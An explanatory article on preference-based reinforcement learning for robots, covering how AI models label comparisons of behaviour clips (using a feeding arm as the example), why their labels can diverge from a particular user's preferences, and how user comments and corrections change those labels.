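# How user feedback corrects AI-generated preferences in robot learning

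## What is a preference model, and why let an AI label the comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a robot by comparison. A teacher looks at two short recordings of the robot's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, a computer program learns to score behaviour, and the robot then practises to raise its scores. The modern form, which uses neural networks for the scoring, dates to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in which people made the choices. Now the teacher is often an AI, either a language model or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. This saves people a lot of tedious work, but it also removes the person whose preferences the robot should learn. Researchers have been looking for ways to let that person correct the AI without having to make every comparison.

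Suppose a robot arm is feeding a person in a chair. Reaching the mouth is easy to score by measuring the distance from spoon to lips and counting less distance as better. If the person wants the spoon to approach gently, on a curve, the equation must also specify how much the path curves and whether the spoon moves slowly all the way or only over the last few centimetres. Most people could not write that equation, and two people would want different ones. But either of them could probably watch two approaches, one after the other, and tell which they preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this task on a physical arm in *PrefCLM*, and their example of a user complaint is that the path to the mouth is "too direct".

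The policy is the learned rule the robot uses to choose its actions. For the feeding arm, it takes in the joint angles and the position of the mouth and outputs the next movement. A reward is a number assigned to each moment of behaviour, and reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as states and actions. A preference label records which of two segments is better, or that they are equal. The reward model, also called a preference model, is a learned function that scores behaviour so that preferred segments score higher.

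Engineers can write the reward by hand instead, and for many tasks they do, but a robot will learn whatever behaviour earns a high reward, even if it isn't what they intended. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while hopping on one leg. After 200 comparisons from a human trainer, it walked on both. *PEBBLE* uses comparisons rather than scores because, according to Lee and colleagues, people find it hard to score a behaviour reliably and much easier to say which of two is better.

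### From a comparison to a reward

The step from choices to scores rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Add up the rewards over each segment and call the totals $R_1$ and $R_0$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a teacher prefers segment 1:

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

Suppose segment 1 is a curved approach with a total of 2, and segment 0 is a straight one with a total of 1. Then $P = e^2/(e^1 + e^2) \approx 0.73$. $P$ depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and equal totals give 0.5.

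To train the reward model, a program compares this probability with the label the teacher actually gave. It uses the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the label becomes more surprising to the model:

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P)\,\right]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the teacher chose the curved approach, 0 if the straight one, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, if the teacher chose the approach the model favors, and $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, if the teacher chose the other. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss.

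A wrong label therefore moves the reward in the wrong direction, and in the example it has a larger effect than a correct one. A label for the curve raises the score of the curved approach and lowers that of the straight one, with a strength of 0.27 (the slope of the loss). A mistaken label for the straight approach reverses both changes, with a strength of 0.73. The more confident the model already is, the more a contradicting label changes the scores.

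Over hundreds of labels, the effect of a teacher's mistakes depends on their pattern. If a teacher always favours the curve but one label in ten is flipped at random, the best-fitting reward gap between the two approaches is ln 9, about 2.2, and the curve still gets the higher reward. Random errors like these shrink the gap without reversing it. But if the teacher mistakes the straight path for the better one every time, the model learns that preference, and more labels of the same kind only make it fit the mistake more closely.

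The method is also imprecise because each label covers a whole segment, while the reward model has to score single moments. Many ways of dividing a segment's score among its moments give the same total, so one comparison isn't enough to determine whether the person liked the curve or the slow last second. Using very short segments doesn't solve this. In the PEBBLE experiments on a four-legged robot, the reward model learned more from longer segments than from single steps, probably because longer segments carry more context.

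### The training loop

PEBBLE is the algorithm on which much of the later work builds. Before it puts any question to a teacher, the robot explores by itself, with a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. A robot that only flails gives a teacher nothing worth comparing. After that the program repeats a cycle:

1. The policy drives the robot, and the program stores each moment in a replay buffer: the state, the action, the state that followed, and the reward that the current reward model assigns.
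2. The program draws pairs of segments from the buffer and asks the teacher for labels. It can favour pairs about which the reward model is unsure, which helped on the four-legged robot and made little difference on simpler bodies.
3. The program fits the reward model to all the labels so far, using the loss above.
4. It goes back through the whole buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new model's score.
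5. The policy trains on the buffer with its new rewards, and the cycle starts again.

Relabelling, the fourth step, makes the third practical. The reward model changes after every batch of labels, so the buffer fills with rewards from outdated versions, and a policy that learns from them is trained towards several goals at once. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by training only on fresh behaviour, which discards most of the robot's experience. Lee and colleagues observed that relabelling lets the robot keep all of its experience, and when they added it on the four-legged walking task, performance rose markedly.

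Old experience can be rescored because each stored moment has a factual part (in this position, with this movement, the spoon ended up there) and an evaluative part, the reward, and a change of taste affects only the reward. If the person in the chair decides on Tuesday that the spoon should come from the side, Monday's thousands of recorded approaches are still true records of how the arm moves, and a new reward model can score them in seconds. But if no approach in the buffer came from the side, rescoring can't create one, and the arm has to try it.

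PEBBLE updates the stored rewards but not the stored preference labels. Labels that the person gave before changing their mind stay in the training set and keep biasing the reward model towards their old preferences. Someone has to discard those pairs or judge them again under the new criteria, and a human teacher who judges them again is repeating work.

### Who does the comparing?

Human labels are affordable for a laboratory. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. PEBBLE needed less labour. It taught a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200, and no experiment took more than an hour of a person's time. However, the trainers were the researchers themselves, who knew what behaviour they wanted.

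Collecting comparisons is less convenient in a household. In the benchmark tests of PrefCLM, budgets ranged from about 600 comparisons for a simple walking task to 5,000 for opening a drawer. At the 2017 rate, one user would spend between half an hour and five hours watching clips for a single task. The user would also have to answer in batches while training runs, because each batch shows what the robot has just learned to do. Few people who need help with eating would put up with that, especially if they had to repeat it when their wishes changed.

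Researchers testing algorithms got around this problem early on by using a scripted teacher, a program that adds up a hand-written reward over each segment and labels the segment with the larger total as better. It can provide labels instantly and for as long as needed, and because the true reward is known, experimenters can measure exactly how well the robot did. In PEBBLE's benchmark tests, a scripted teacher gave up to 1,400 labels per task. With that many labels, the robot did as well on three locomotion tasks as one trained directly on the true reward.

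People are not perfectly consistent, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses scripted teachers with human failings. One multiplies the totals in the Bradley-Terry formula by a "rationality constant". At zero the teacher chooses at random, at one it picks our curved approach 73 per cent of the time, and at very large values it always picks it. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip than the beginning, as a viewer with a short memory might. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is any good, declare ties, or flip one answer in ten. Ties and skipped pairs did no harm, and they helped on the harder four-legged task. Wrong labels did do harm, and both algorithms tested, including PEBBLE, often did badly with the teacher that made mistakes and the one whose random choices were weighted by reward.

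A scripted teacher needs the reward function in advance, however well it mimics human error. For the feeding arm, somebody would first have to write "gently, on a curve" as an equation, and anyone who could do that would not need preference learning. A scripted teacher can therefore show that an algorithm recovers a known reward, but it cannot be used to find out what the person being fed wants.

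AI teachers are the other substitute, and they start from a description in words. They are among the many methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 such methods and sorts them by what they judge, such as whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two executions is better. A preference label records the last of these judgements, and AI teachers differ mainly in the input they use to make it.

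#### Teachers that look at images

The early landmark is *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which kept the PEBBLE loop and used a vision-language model as the teacher. The model received a one-sentence goal and two camera images. A first prompt asked it to describe and compare the images, and a second asked it to turn that analysis into a label: first image better, second image better, or no discernible difference. The program discarded pairs with the third label. Requesting the label without the analysis gave worse results on three of the four tasks used to test this change.

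On seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope, this teacher matched or beat a scripted one on all but cloth folding. Asking the same model for a score between 0 and 1 did worse on every task. For the drawer, it returned mostly zeros, so the reward model learned to output zero. Scores from CLIP, a fast vision-language embedding model that measures how well an image matches a text, were good enough only for the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. Comparisons therefore seem to suit AI teachers for much the same reason they suit people. The comparison labels were also more often correct when the two images differed more in progress towards the goal.

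One result suggests that scripted teachers can be an unreliable benchmark. In a task where the arm sweeps a cube into a hole, the AI teacher beat the scripted teacher. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was the official reward, which gives the robot credit for grasping the cube even though sweeping doesn't require it.

Each segment was a single image, which is a problem for the feeding arm because a straight approach and a curved one end in the same picture, with the spoon at the mouth. On three of the tasks, the experimenters also made the robot transparent so that the model would focus on the object. That is sensible if only the drawer matters, but it removes the evidence needed to address a user's complaint about how the arm moves.

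#### Teachers that read movement data

An AI teacher can instead read numerical records of the robot's state. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model the recorded states of a four-legged robot, including its speed, body height, tilt and which feet touched the ground. The prompt described the task, explained each variable and suggested some criteria. It encouraged the model to adapt those criteria to the stage of training, giving more weight to standing up early on and to the details of the gait later. Each query covered five pairs. The labels for a full training run cost about $2.50 to $3 with a small model. With a larger one they cost $40 to $50, which is no less than the cost of Christiano's five hours of human labour, so an AI teacher reliably saves people's time but not always money.

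LAPP shows that an instruction about how to do a task can change the way a robot moves, by shaping the labels and the reward model trained on them. At the same walking speed, a robot took 4.54 steps a second with a prompt for a quick cadence, 1.67 with a prompt for a slow one, and 2.78 without the learned preferences. A physical robot also trotted or bounded depending on the prompt. However, cadence is easy to count, unlike gentleness, and the experimenters added the learned reward to a hand-written one rather than replacing it.

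LAPP also allows for bad labels. It assumes that 15 per cent of the AI's labels are random, with either answer equally likely, and adjusts the Bradley-Terry probability to match. Our 0.73 becomes 0.70, and the loss from a contradicting label falls from 1.31 to 1.19. More important, the loss from a single label can no longer exceed about 2.6, whereas before it had no limit if the preference model was confident in the opposite answer. This protects against scattered errors, but not against an AI that is consistently wrong.

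Jian and colleagues drop stale labels and retrain on recent behaviour. When they instead drew the same number of labels from the whole run, the robot could no longer control its gait, and its backflip stalled at 40 degrees of rotation, whereas with the full method it reached 360. The older labels both compare clumsy early behaviour and reflect earlier criteria, so the test does not show how much each contributed to the worse results.

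In the newest work of this kind, *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini ranked each pair separately on how well the robot kept to the commanded speed, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. The reward model learned a score for each criterion and combined the scores in a weighted sum. On four simulated terrains, robots trained this way, with no hand-written reward, matched or beat those trained on an expert's reward. People still set the weights, giving smoothness 0.1 and speed 1.5 on flat ground, and smoothness 0.25 on stairs.

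Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, note that language models reading numerical data follow a movement through time well but can hallucinate events when they must infer fine spatial contact from text, while image-based teachers see whether the goal is reached but miss the motion on the way. PRIMT uses both. When they disagree, it gives more weight to the image-based label if the two segments look different, and to the label based on numerical data if they move differently. This makes sense for a feeding task, where the spoon must reach the mouth and also move nicely on the way.

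#### Teachers that write scoring code

Some AI teachers score each segment separately instead of examining pairs. In PrefCLM, language models write evaluation functions that score whole segments, and the scores decide each comparison. These functions are code that takes almost no compute to run, so they can rescore old segments whenever the criteria change, and a person who knows some programming can read them to see what they measure. However, they can only use quantities that the robot records. Systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward also have a language model write code, but they use the code's output directly as the reward, so no reward model has to learn from comparisons.

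### Where a person can step in

Suppose an AI teacher has labelled a few thousand pairs, and the robot arm now brings the spoon quickly and straight to the mouth. This is good feeding by the teacher's criteria, but the person being fed dislikes it. That person can try to correct it by changing the criteria, the labels or the reward model.

Changing the criteria means changing the prompt the AI teacher uses to judge comparisons, or the code it wrote to judge them. One spoken sentence can alter every later label, and every earlier one too if the teacher relabels the stored pairs. This is useful when the AI understands the feedback, but it has to turn a phrase like "less direct" into something it can check, and a misreading affects just as many labels.

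A person who corrects labels doesn't have to put their preference into words. They see two approaches, along with the AI's choice of the better one, and overrule that choice. Each correction is exact but covers only one pair, so a handful of corrections is outnumbered by thousands of AI labels that contradict them. Their effect therefore depends largely on which pairs the person sees and how much weight their answers are given.

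The person's comparisons can also be used to adjust the trained reward model directly, by changing its scores or weights like those in MAPL. This takes little data when the model already measures what the person cares about but scores it wrongly. If nothing in the model's inputs reflects the shape of the path, adjusting the weights won't make the spoon follow a curve. In all three cases, the arm moves as before until the policy has trained on the new reward, so how soon its motion improves after a complaint depends heavily on how much old experience the program can relabel and reuse.

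## How do an AI teacher's labels depart from what a user wants?

Suppose the AI teacher compares a curved approach of the spoon with a straight one and labels the straight one better, but the person being fed prefers the curve. Three things could have made the label wrong for that person. The AI may have failed to detect the curve. It may have detected the curve but given it no weight, because the prompt specified only that food should reach the mouth. Or the prompt may have specified a comfortable approach, and the AI may have correctly judged that most people find a short path comfortable.

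The arm's movement and the user's complaint are the same in each case, but each case needs a different fix. If the AI can't detect the curve, it needs a better camera angle, an easier pair of clips or a stronger model, and a description of the user's taste won't help. If the prompt left the curve out, adding a sentence may be enough. If the user's preferences differ from most people's, the AI needs information about that user. Asking the AI to describe both clips before it chooses is a simple way to tell whether it missed the curve or the prompt left it out, although a model's description doesn't always reflect how it reached its label.

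### The AI misreads the behaviour

Vision-language models have the most trouble with images that look alike. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*SPEAR*, 2026) tested five open models of 8 to 78 billion parameters on simulated tasks such as opening a drawer. They gave each model two frames from one demonstration and asked it which showed more progress. The correct answer was the later frame, but the model could also decline to answer.

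| Frames apart | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

The figures are averages over four tasks, except in the last two rows, which cover three and two of those tasks respectively. Out of 100 nearly identical pairs, the models declined about 76, wasting a query each time, and got about 15 right and 9 wrong.

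The usual way of choosing pairs makes this worse. Many programs request labels for the pairs on which the reward model is least certain, and the AI often can't tell those pairs apart either. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict whether the AI would answer, and chose pairs by multiplying that probability by the information they expected from the answer. They tested the selection rules on drawer opening with a simulated labeller that had the error rates of the five models. The robot's final success rate was 14 per cent when the program chose pairs at random, 21 per cent when it used uncertainty alone, 70 per cent when it used answerability alone, and 81 per cent when it used both. Favouring visibly different pairs probably has a drawback for personal preferences. A spoon that slows down over the last few centimetres looks much like one that doesn't, so the rule may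 skip the comparisons this user cares about.

Some misreadings come from how the model is prompted. Wu and colleagues found that, with the prompt from RL-VLM-F, models tended to favour the later candidate and attributed details of one image to the other. Both errors largely went away when the model analysed each candidate separately before comparing them.

#### Failed and near-miss behaviour

Two frames from a good demonstration are a fairly easy test because nothing in them goes wrong, but a robot in training fails most of the time. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected 976 recordings at three institutions. None of the recordings were in the training data of the models they compared. They checked whether each model's final scores correctly ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the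 right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

GPT-5-mini, prompted to estimate progress, scored 0.19. RoboReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to grade robot videos from 1 to 5, scored 0.50 in its smaller version and 0.47 in its larger one. Robometer, the new model, scored 0.64. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means about 82 pairs in 100 are in the right order, and 0.19 means about 60.

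A more common test, which measures whether a model's score rises steadily through a video of a successful attempt, does not reveal these differences. Both versions of RoboReward did well on it, with a correlation of 0.88, but any score that goes up with time would do well. When Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer only to predict progress, it reached 0.93 on this test but just 0.31 on ranking attempts. Training it to compare attempts as well raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the data raised it to 0.64, while the score on the common test hardly changed. These results suggest that models need examples of bad behaviour to recognise it.

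Liang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of robotic reward models, which uses a different benchmark of 1,117 real-robot videos and 27 evaluators. The best final scores were good enough to sort whole attempts, but the moment-by-moment scores followed how far the attempt had run more closely than the actual state of the task. No evaluator flagged that the camera view it needed was missing. This matters for the feeding arm because a camera in line with the spoon's path can't show how much the path curves.

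These errors get worse when a robot trains on them. In the Robometer experiments, RoboReward often gave the highest score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. A robot arm's success rate rose from 20 per cent to 55 per cent with RoboReward and to 85 per cent with Robometer. The survey also describes a real-robot test by Tian and colleagues, in which learned reward models gave too much reward to behaviour that was unsafe or only looked like the task, and that human evaluators rejected.

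#### Contradictory judgements

An AI teacher's labels can also contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI teacher give grades from 1 to 5 to robot videos and to answers to questions about such videos, and also compare these items in pairs. In 20.15 per cent of the training pairs, the teacher preferred the item it had graded lower.

The comparisons were closer to human judgement than the grades were. On 1,000 test items with human ratings, the best small model's comparisons had a correlation of 0.55 with people's preferences, while its grades had a correlation of 0.42. But the comparisons are still far from perfect. GPT-5-mini agreed with the human label on 82 per cent of pairs of robot videos, and the smaller RoboReward model agreed on 58 per cent.

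Wang and colleagues removed every contradiction from the training data by keeping the comparisons and editing the grades. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their grades in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The program averages the two grades that are out of order and rounds up, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5. They proved that the edit, before rounding, never moves the grades further from the true ones if the comparisons are correct. If the AI consistently prefers the straight path in direct comparisons, the procedure will change the grades to match.

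### The instruction leaves the preference unsaid

An AI teacher might accurately describe two clips of a robot bringing a spoon to a person's mouth in different ways and still produce a useless label. If the prompt asks only that the spoon reach the mouth, both clips succeed, so the AI has to call a tie or use a default, such as preferring the shorter path.

What the reward model learns from a tie depends on how the training program handles it. RL-VLM-F and SPEAR discard ties, so the reward model learns nothing about the curve from those pairs. Keeping ties with a label of 0.5 trains the reward model to treat the curve as irrelevant. If the model already assigns a probability of 0.73 to the curve being preferred, a tie pulls the two scores together with a strength of 0.23 (0.73 − 0.5), and repeated ties would eventually make them equal. A default is worse, because it trains the model toward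 the opposite of what the user wants.

Researchers have measured this problem much less than misreading, partly because a benchmark's reference labels rarely reflect preferences that nobody stated. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) provide limited evidence in *VLP*, for which they trained a model to compare robot videos against a written instruction. Its labels agreed with the benchmark's 97.4 per cent of the time with familiar instructions, 97.0 per cent with full descriptions in new words, and 95.8 per cent with short phrases. They attribute the drop to phrases that contain too little information about the task. The drop is small, but even the short phrases named the goal, and the labels depended only on progress towards it.

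Changing the colour of the object in the instruction, even to the wrong colour, left the model's accuracy at 97.0 per cent. This is harmless when both videos show the same object, because its colour can't help the model choose between them. High accuracy on such a test therefore doesn't show that the model takes in every detail of an instruction, and a user's preference may depend on one of those details.

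People often hint at what they want. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for personal preferences in which some prompts imply a preference through context and others state it explicitly in ordinary wording. In the contextual prompts, a remark that guests will use the items immediately replaces "speed up", and a warning that a mug has just come out of the microwave replaces a request to hold it by the handle. A robot policy trained on clearly labelled preferences scored 82 per cent for satisfying them, but 43 per cent on the contextual prompts. Its task completion rate fell from 85 to 44 per cent, but when it did complete the task it nearly always satisfied the preference. The lower score therefore seems to come more from errors about the task than from errors about the user's wishes. When the training mixture also included ordinary tasks with no preference,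 the contextual score rose to 70 per cent.

If the user hasn't said which path the robot should take and nothing in the situation suggests it, the AI can only guess. Stating the criterion can work well as a remedy when the AI can observe it, as when Jian and colleagues' prompts made a robot step faster or slower.

### The label fits most people but not this user

People will want household robots to do the same task in different ways. In the LIBERO-PeRM benchmark, a preference limits how the robot reaches a goal without changing the goal. The benchmark has 37 preferences of three types. Motion preferences concern the path or speed, such as keeping away from part of the table. Skill preferences concern a single action, such as setting a mug down with its handle facing outward. User profiles affect which object or place the robot should choose. For example, if a user likes to protect table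 surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

Li and colleagues score task success and preference satisfaction separately. Each attempt gets a satisfaction grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed task counts as 0 whatever its grade. For $N$ attempts, the satisfaction score is

$$SA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n d_n$$

where $G_n$ is 1 if attempt $n$ completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and $d_n$ is the grade. A program calculates it, sometimes with a vision-language model checking images, so it measures whether the robot followed a preference and not whether a person was pleased.

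The experiments tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. None had been trained on the preferences, but the prompt stated them. The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5 per cent of the tasks with motion preferences but scored 24.4 per cent for satisfaction. With skill preferences, it completed 100 per cent and scored 25 per cent. Satisfaction was about a quarter of task success in both cases, as it would be if every completed task earned the second-lowest grade. π0.5 did the tasks in its usual way without following the preferences. With user profiles, which often require a different object, satisfaction was 19 per cent.

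Fine-tuning on demonstrations of the preferences raised satisfaction to 85 per cent for both motion and profiles, and 77 per cent for skills. Overall satisfaction fell to 28 per cent when the robot faced the same tasks and preferences in an unfamiliar room layout. The robot successfully combined two preferences it had learned separately 25 per cent of the time.

These tests evaluate robot policies rather than AI teachers, and each prompt states the user's preference, so the robot doesn't have to discover it. They still show that a robot can score almost perfectly on task success while failing to meet its user's preferences, so an AI teacher's success on ordinary tasks is little evidence that its labels match those preferences. Li and colleagues' only human evidence is a survey in which 15 people rated the preferences 8.35 out of 10 for plausibility.

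#### Finding a minority in the labels

When many people label the same pairs, their answers can show that they want different things. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights each labeller's vote with the spectral meta-learner, a method that needs no correct answers. It calculates how strongly each labeller's answers vary together with everyone else's, then finds the pattern that accounts for most of the agreement (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). Each labeller's value in that pattern is the weight of their vote.

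The test of minority views used a simulated hopping robot and 15 simulated users. Eleven preferred the robot to move forward quickly and four preferred it to jump high. After 100 comparisons, a weight near zero separated the two groups. With 110 users in the majority and 40 in the minority, a clustering program identified the two groups without being given the number of groups. The labels Chhan and colleagues then computed for each group were wrong about 1 per cent of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

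The method found the groups only while the robot was still fairly unskilled. After four times as much training, the attempts that went furthest also jumped highest, so both groups chose the same clips and the split disappeared. Users may therefore agree only because the clips did not differ in the ways they disagree about. For example, if the feeding arm moves in a straight line in every clip, people who love a curved approach and people who hate it will give the same labels.

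Using the combined label for everyone would also be a mistake. A labeller with a negative weight has their answers reversed. This makes sense for someone who is confused or malicious, but it also turns a minority user's honest answer into a vote for the other clip. Chhan and colleagues suggest learning a separate reward for each group. That requires every user to label every pair, and they haven't yet tested the method with real people.

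### Independent errors and shared bias

Adding labellers is an obvious response to unreliable labels, and it works well against some errors. Suppose eleven labellers each get a comparison wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them err:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{11-k}\approx 0.078$$

A group of labellers who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time is collectively wrong about 8 per cent of the time. That individual error rate is realistic. Chhan and colleagues gave most of their simulated users error rates between 15 and 40 per cent, based on an earlier study of people. Their weighted vote did better than a simple majority in about 90 per cent of simulated crowds, usually by less than four percentage points.

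The calculation assumes that the labellers make mistakes independently. If all eleven ignored the curve and preferred the shorter path, the majority would be wrong on every pair where the curve decides what the user wants. Adding a hundred more labellers with the same habit would not correct those errors.

Real labels will contain both kinds of error. Suppose the correct label depends on the curve in one pair out of five, and the labellers always get those pairs wrong. On the other four, each labeller errs independently 30 per cent of the time. One labeller is then wrong on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44 per cent of all pairs, and a majority vote of eleven is wrong on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.078, or about 26 per cent. Adding more labellers can't bring the figure below 20 per cent, and a growing share of the remaining errors concerns the curve. The labels therefore look more reliable as labellers are added, but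 the reward model learns to favour bringing the spoon in straight, with increasing confidence.

Repeated queries to one AI model are especially prone to this because every answer comes from the same training, prompt and camera. In PRIMT, Wang and colleagues query each model several times, shuffle the order of the clips and take a majority vote. Shuffling turns a bias toward the second clip into something close to random error, which the vote can reduce. But shuffling won't make the model account for the curve if the prompt doesn't mention it.

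### What stronger models can and cannot fix

AI teachers do well on standard tasks despite these errors. Liu and colleagues tested their VLP model on five simulated tasks that it hadn't seen in training, with 100 labels for each task. They ran three learning algorithms with VLP's labels and with those of a scripted teacher. Average success was higher with VLP's labels for all three algorithms, at 71.0 per cent against 62.9 for the first, 57.5 against 55.2 for the second and 83.8 against 78.0 for the third.

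Liu and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's hand-written rewards don't always reflect the task's goal. Their AI labels matched all the scripted ones on two tasks, so the whole gain came from tasks where the labels differed. On the button-pressing task, only 7 per cent of labels differed, yet success with the first algorithm rose from 73 to 90 per cent. Either those few labels mattered a lot or part of the gain is luck.

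PRIMT was competitive with a scripted teacher on eight tasks and beat it on two, sweeping an object into a hole and inserting a peg. SPEAR averaged 88.9 per cent success on six tasks, compared with 51.4 per cent for PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. Both results depend on more than labels, since PRIMT also has a language model generate example movements, and SPEAR starts the robot off with reward code written by a model. Still, the results show that AI labels can be good enough for a robot to learn ordinary tasks without a person.

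Misreading should also become rarer as models improve. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in PRIMT with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, performance fell by 16 to 26 per cent. Most of the models tested for misreading were small. Better training data may help as much as size. In the TrustRoboReward experiments, the model with 8 billion parameters did no better overall than the one with 4 billion, but both easily beat the same models without the extra training.

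Matching a scripted teacher doesn't show that an AI understands a particular user. Two people might give the arm the same instructions in the same circumstances, though one wants the curve and the other the straight path. If the AI is given the same clips and words for both, it has no basis for labelling them differently, so its choice will be wrong for one of them however intelligent it is. Where users split eleven to four, the best single set of labels suits the eleven. On pairs of clips where the two groups disagree, those labels are right for the eleven, or 73 per cent of users, and always wrong for the other four.

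A stronger model can reduce how much the user has to explain. It can infer that a hot mug should be held by the handle, or notice that an instruction is ambiguous and ask. But it can't infer an arbitrary taste from information that doesn't depend on that taste. The user has to supply something, such as a remark, a correction or a few choices between clips. That feedback can only have an effect if the reward model's inputs record the path.

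A small amount of user feedback may be enough. People make labelling mistakes too, but a user's random mistakes scatter around their own preference, so the majority of their repeated answers tends to match it. If a user errs independently on 30 per cent of comparisons and compares curved and straight approaches eleven times, the majority of their answers will favour the path they prefer about 92 per cent of the time.

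## How can a user's comment change the criteria the AI teacher applies?

A comment is the easiest kind of feedback for a user to give. A person being fed by a robot can say that the spoon's path is too direct as soon as they notice it, without watching pairs of clips. But it is difficult to turn that comment into labels. PrefCLM, by Wang and colleagues, does this with a group of language models that each write an evaluation function. A fusion rule combines the functions' scores into preference labels, and when the user comments, every model rewrites its function.

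### Writing and screening the criteria

Each language model receives a short task description and an outline of the simulator's code, which lists the quantities the robot records. For the feeding arm, these include the positions of the spoon and the mouth, the forces on the person, the joint angles and the state of the food. If the function a model writes crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.

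The functions differ even when they come from the same model. For a button-pressing task, one gave some credit at every distance from the button, while another counted the moments when the gripper was within five centimetres. A function for the feeding arm gave up to 30 of its 100 points for bringing the spoon close to the mouth, 25 for low contact forces, 20 for smooth movement and 15 for holding the spoon steady. None of these four terms rewards a curved path.

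PrefCLM can screen the functions before using them. An expert labels 15 pairs of segments, and each function labels the same pairs by preferring the segment it scores higher. The program then compares the two lists of labels, $E$ and $F$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{E\cdot F}{\lVert E\rVert\,\lVert F\rVert}$$

It keeps functions that score above 0.5 on walking tasks and above 0.6 on arm tasks. How strict these thresholds are depends on how the labels are coded as numbers. The paper codes them as 0 and 1, so only the pairs labelled 1 add to the similarity. On a balanced set of pairs, a function that answered at random would score about 0.5, and one that always answered 1 about 0.7. If the labels were −1 and 1, a function would have to agree with the expert on at least 12 of the 15 pairs to pass 0.5. Wang and colleagues give the range of the similarity as −1 to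 1, which fits this stricter coding, so the formula may just be loosely written.

Screening helped most with walking on four legs and opening a drawer, two tasks that the robot only partly learned without it. The 15 labels come from an expert, so they can remove functions that misjudge the task, but they don't show what a particular user likes.

### Combining the scores

The functions use different scales, so PrefCLM first turns each model's two scores into shares. If a model scores the direct path $s_D$ and the curved path $s_C$, the direct path's share is $p_D = s_D/(s_D+s_C)$ and the curved path's share is $1 - p_D$.

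It then fuses the models' opinions with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that lets each source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Every model has one unit of belief to divide among "direct" ($D$), "curved" ($C$) and "undecided" ($U$):

$$m(U) = \varphi\,(1-|p_D-p_C|)$$
$$m(D) = p_D\,(1-m(U)), \qquad m(C) = p_C\,(1-m(U))$$

In the mass functions, the indecision parameter $\varphi$ is the most belief a model can leave undecided, which happens when it scores both segments equally. Wang and colleagues set $\varphi$ to 0.3 in their benchmark experiments.

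Dempster's rule combines two models by multiplying their beliefs. "Direct" from one model is compatible with "direct" or "undecided" from the other, and all such products count towards the direct path. "Direct" from one and "curved" from the other is a contradiction. The rule adds up the contradictions as $K$, discards them, and scales up what is left:

$$m(D) = \frac{m_1(D)\,m_2(D) + m_1(D)\,m_2(U) + m_1(U)\,m_2(D)}{1-K}$$
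$$K = m_1(D)\,m_2(C) + m_1(C)\,m_2(D)$$

The formula for the curved path has the same form, and the undecided belief is $m_1(U)\,m_2(U)/(1-K)$. If there are more than two models, the program combines the result with each additional model's beliefs in turn. The option with the most belief at the end becomes the label.

### How one comment flips a label

Suppose two models compare a direct path with a curved one. Both favour the direct path, the first by 0.60 to 0.40 and the second by 0.55 to 0.45. The user then asks for a more natural, curved path. The first model makes its smoothness term stricter, which doesn't change its shares for this pair. The second adds a term for curvature and now favours the curved path by 0.70 to 0.30.

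| | Direct | Curved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, before and after | 0.456 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| Model 2, before | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.270 |
| **Fused, before** | **0.55** | **0.36** | **0.09** |
| Model 2, after | 0.246 | 0.574 | 0.180 |
| **Fused, after** | **0.38** | **0.55** | **0.07** |

After the comment, the contradictions add up to $K = 0.456 \times 0.574 + 0.304 \times 0.246 \approx 0.337$. The products that support the curve total 0.367, and dividing that by $1 - 0.337$ gives 0.55. The label changes from direct to curved, even though only one of the two models now prefers the curve and a majority vote would be tied.

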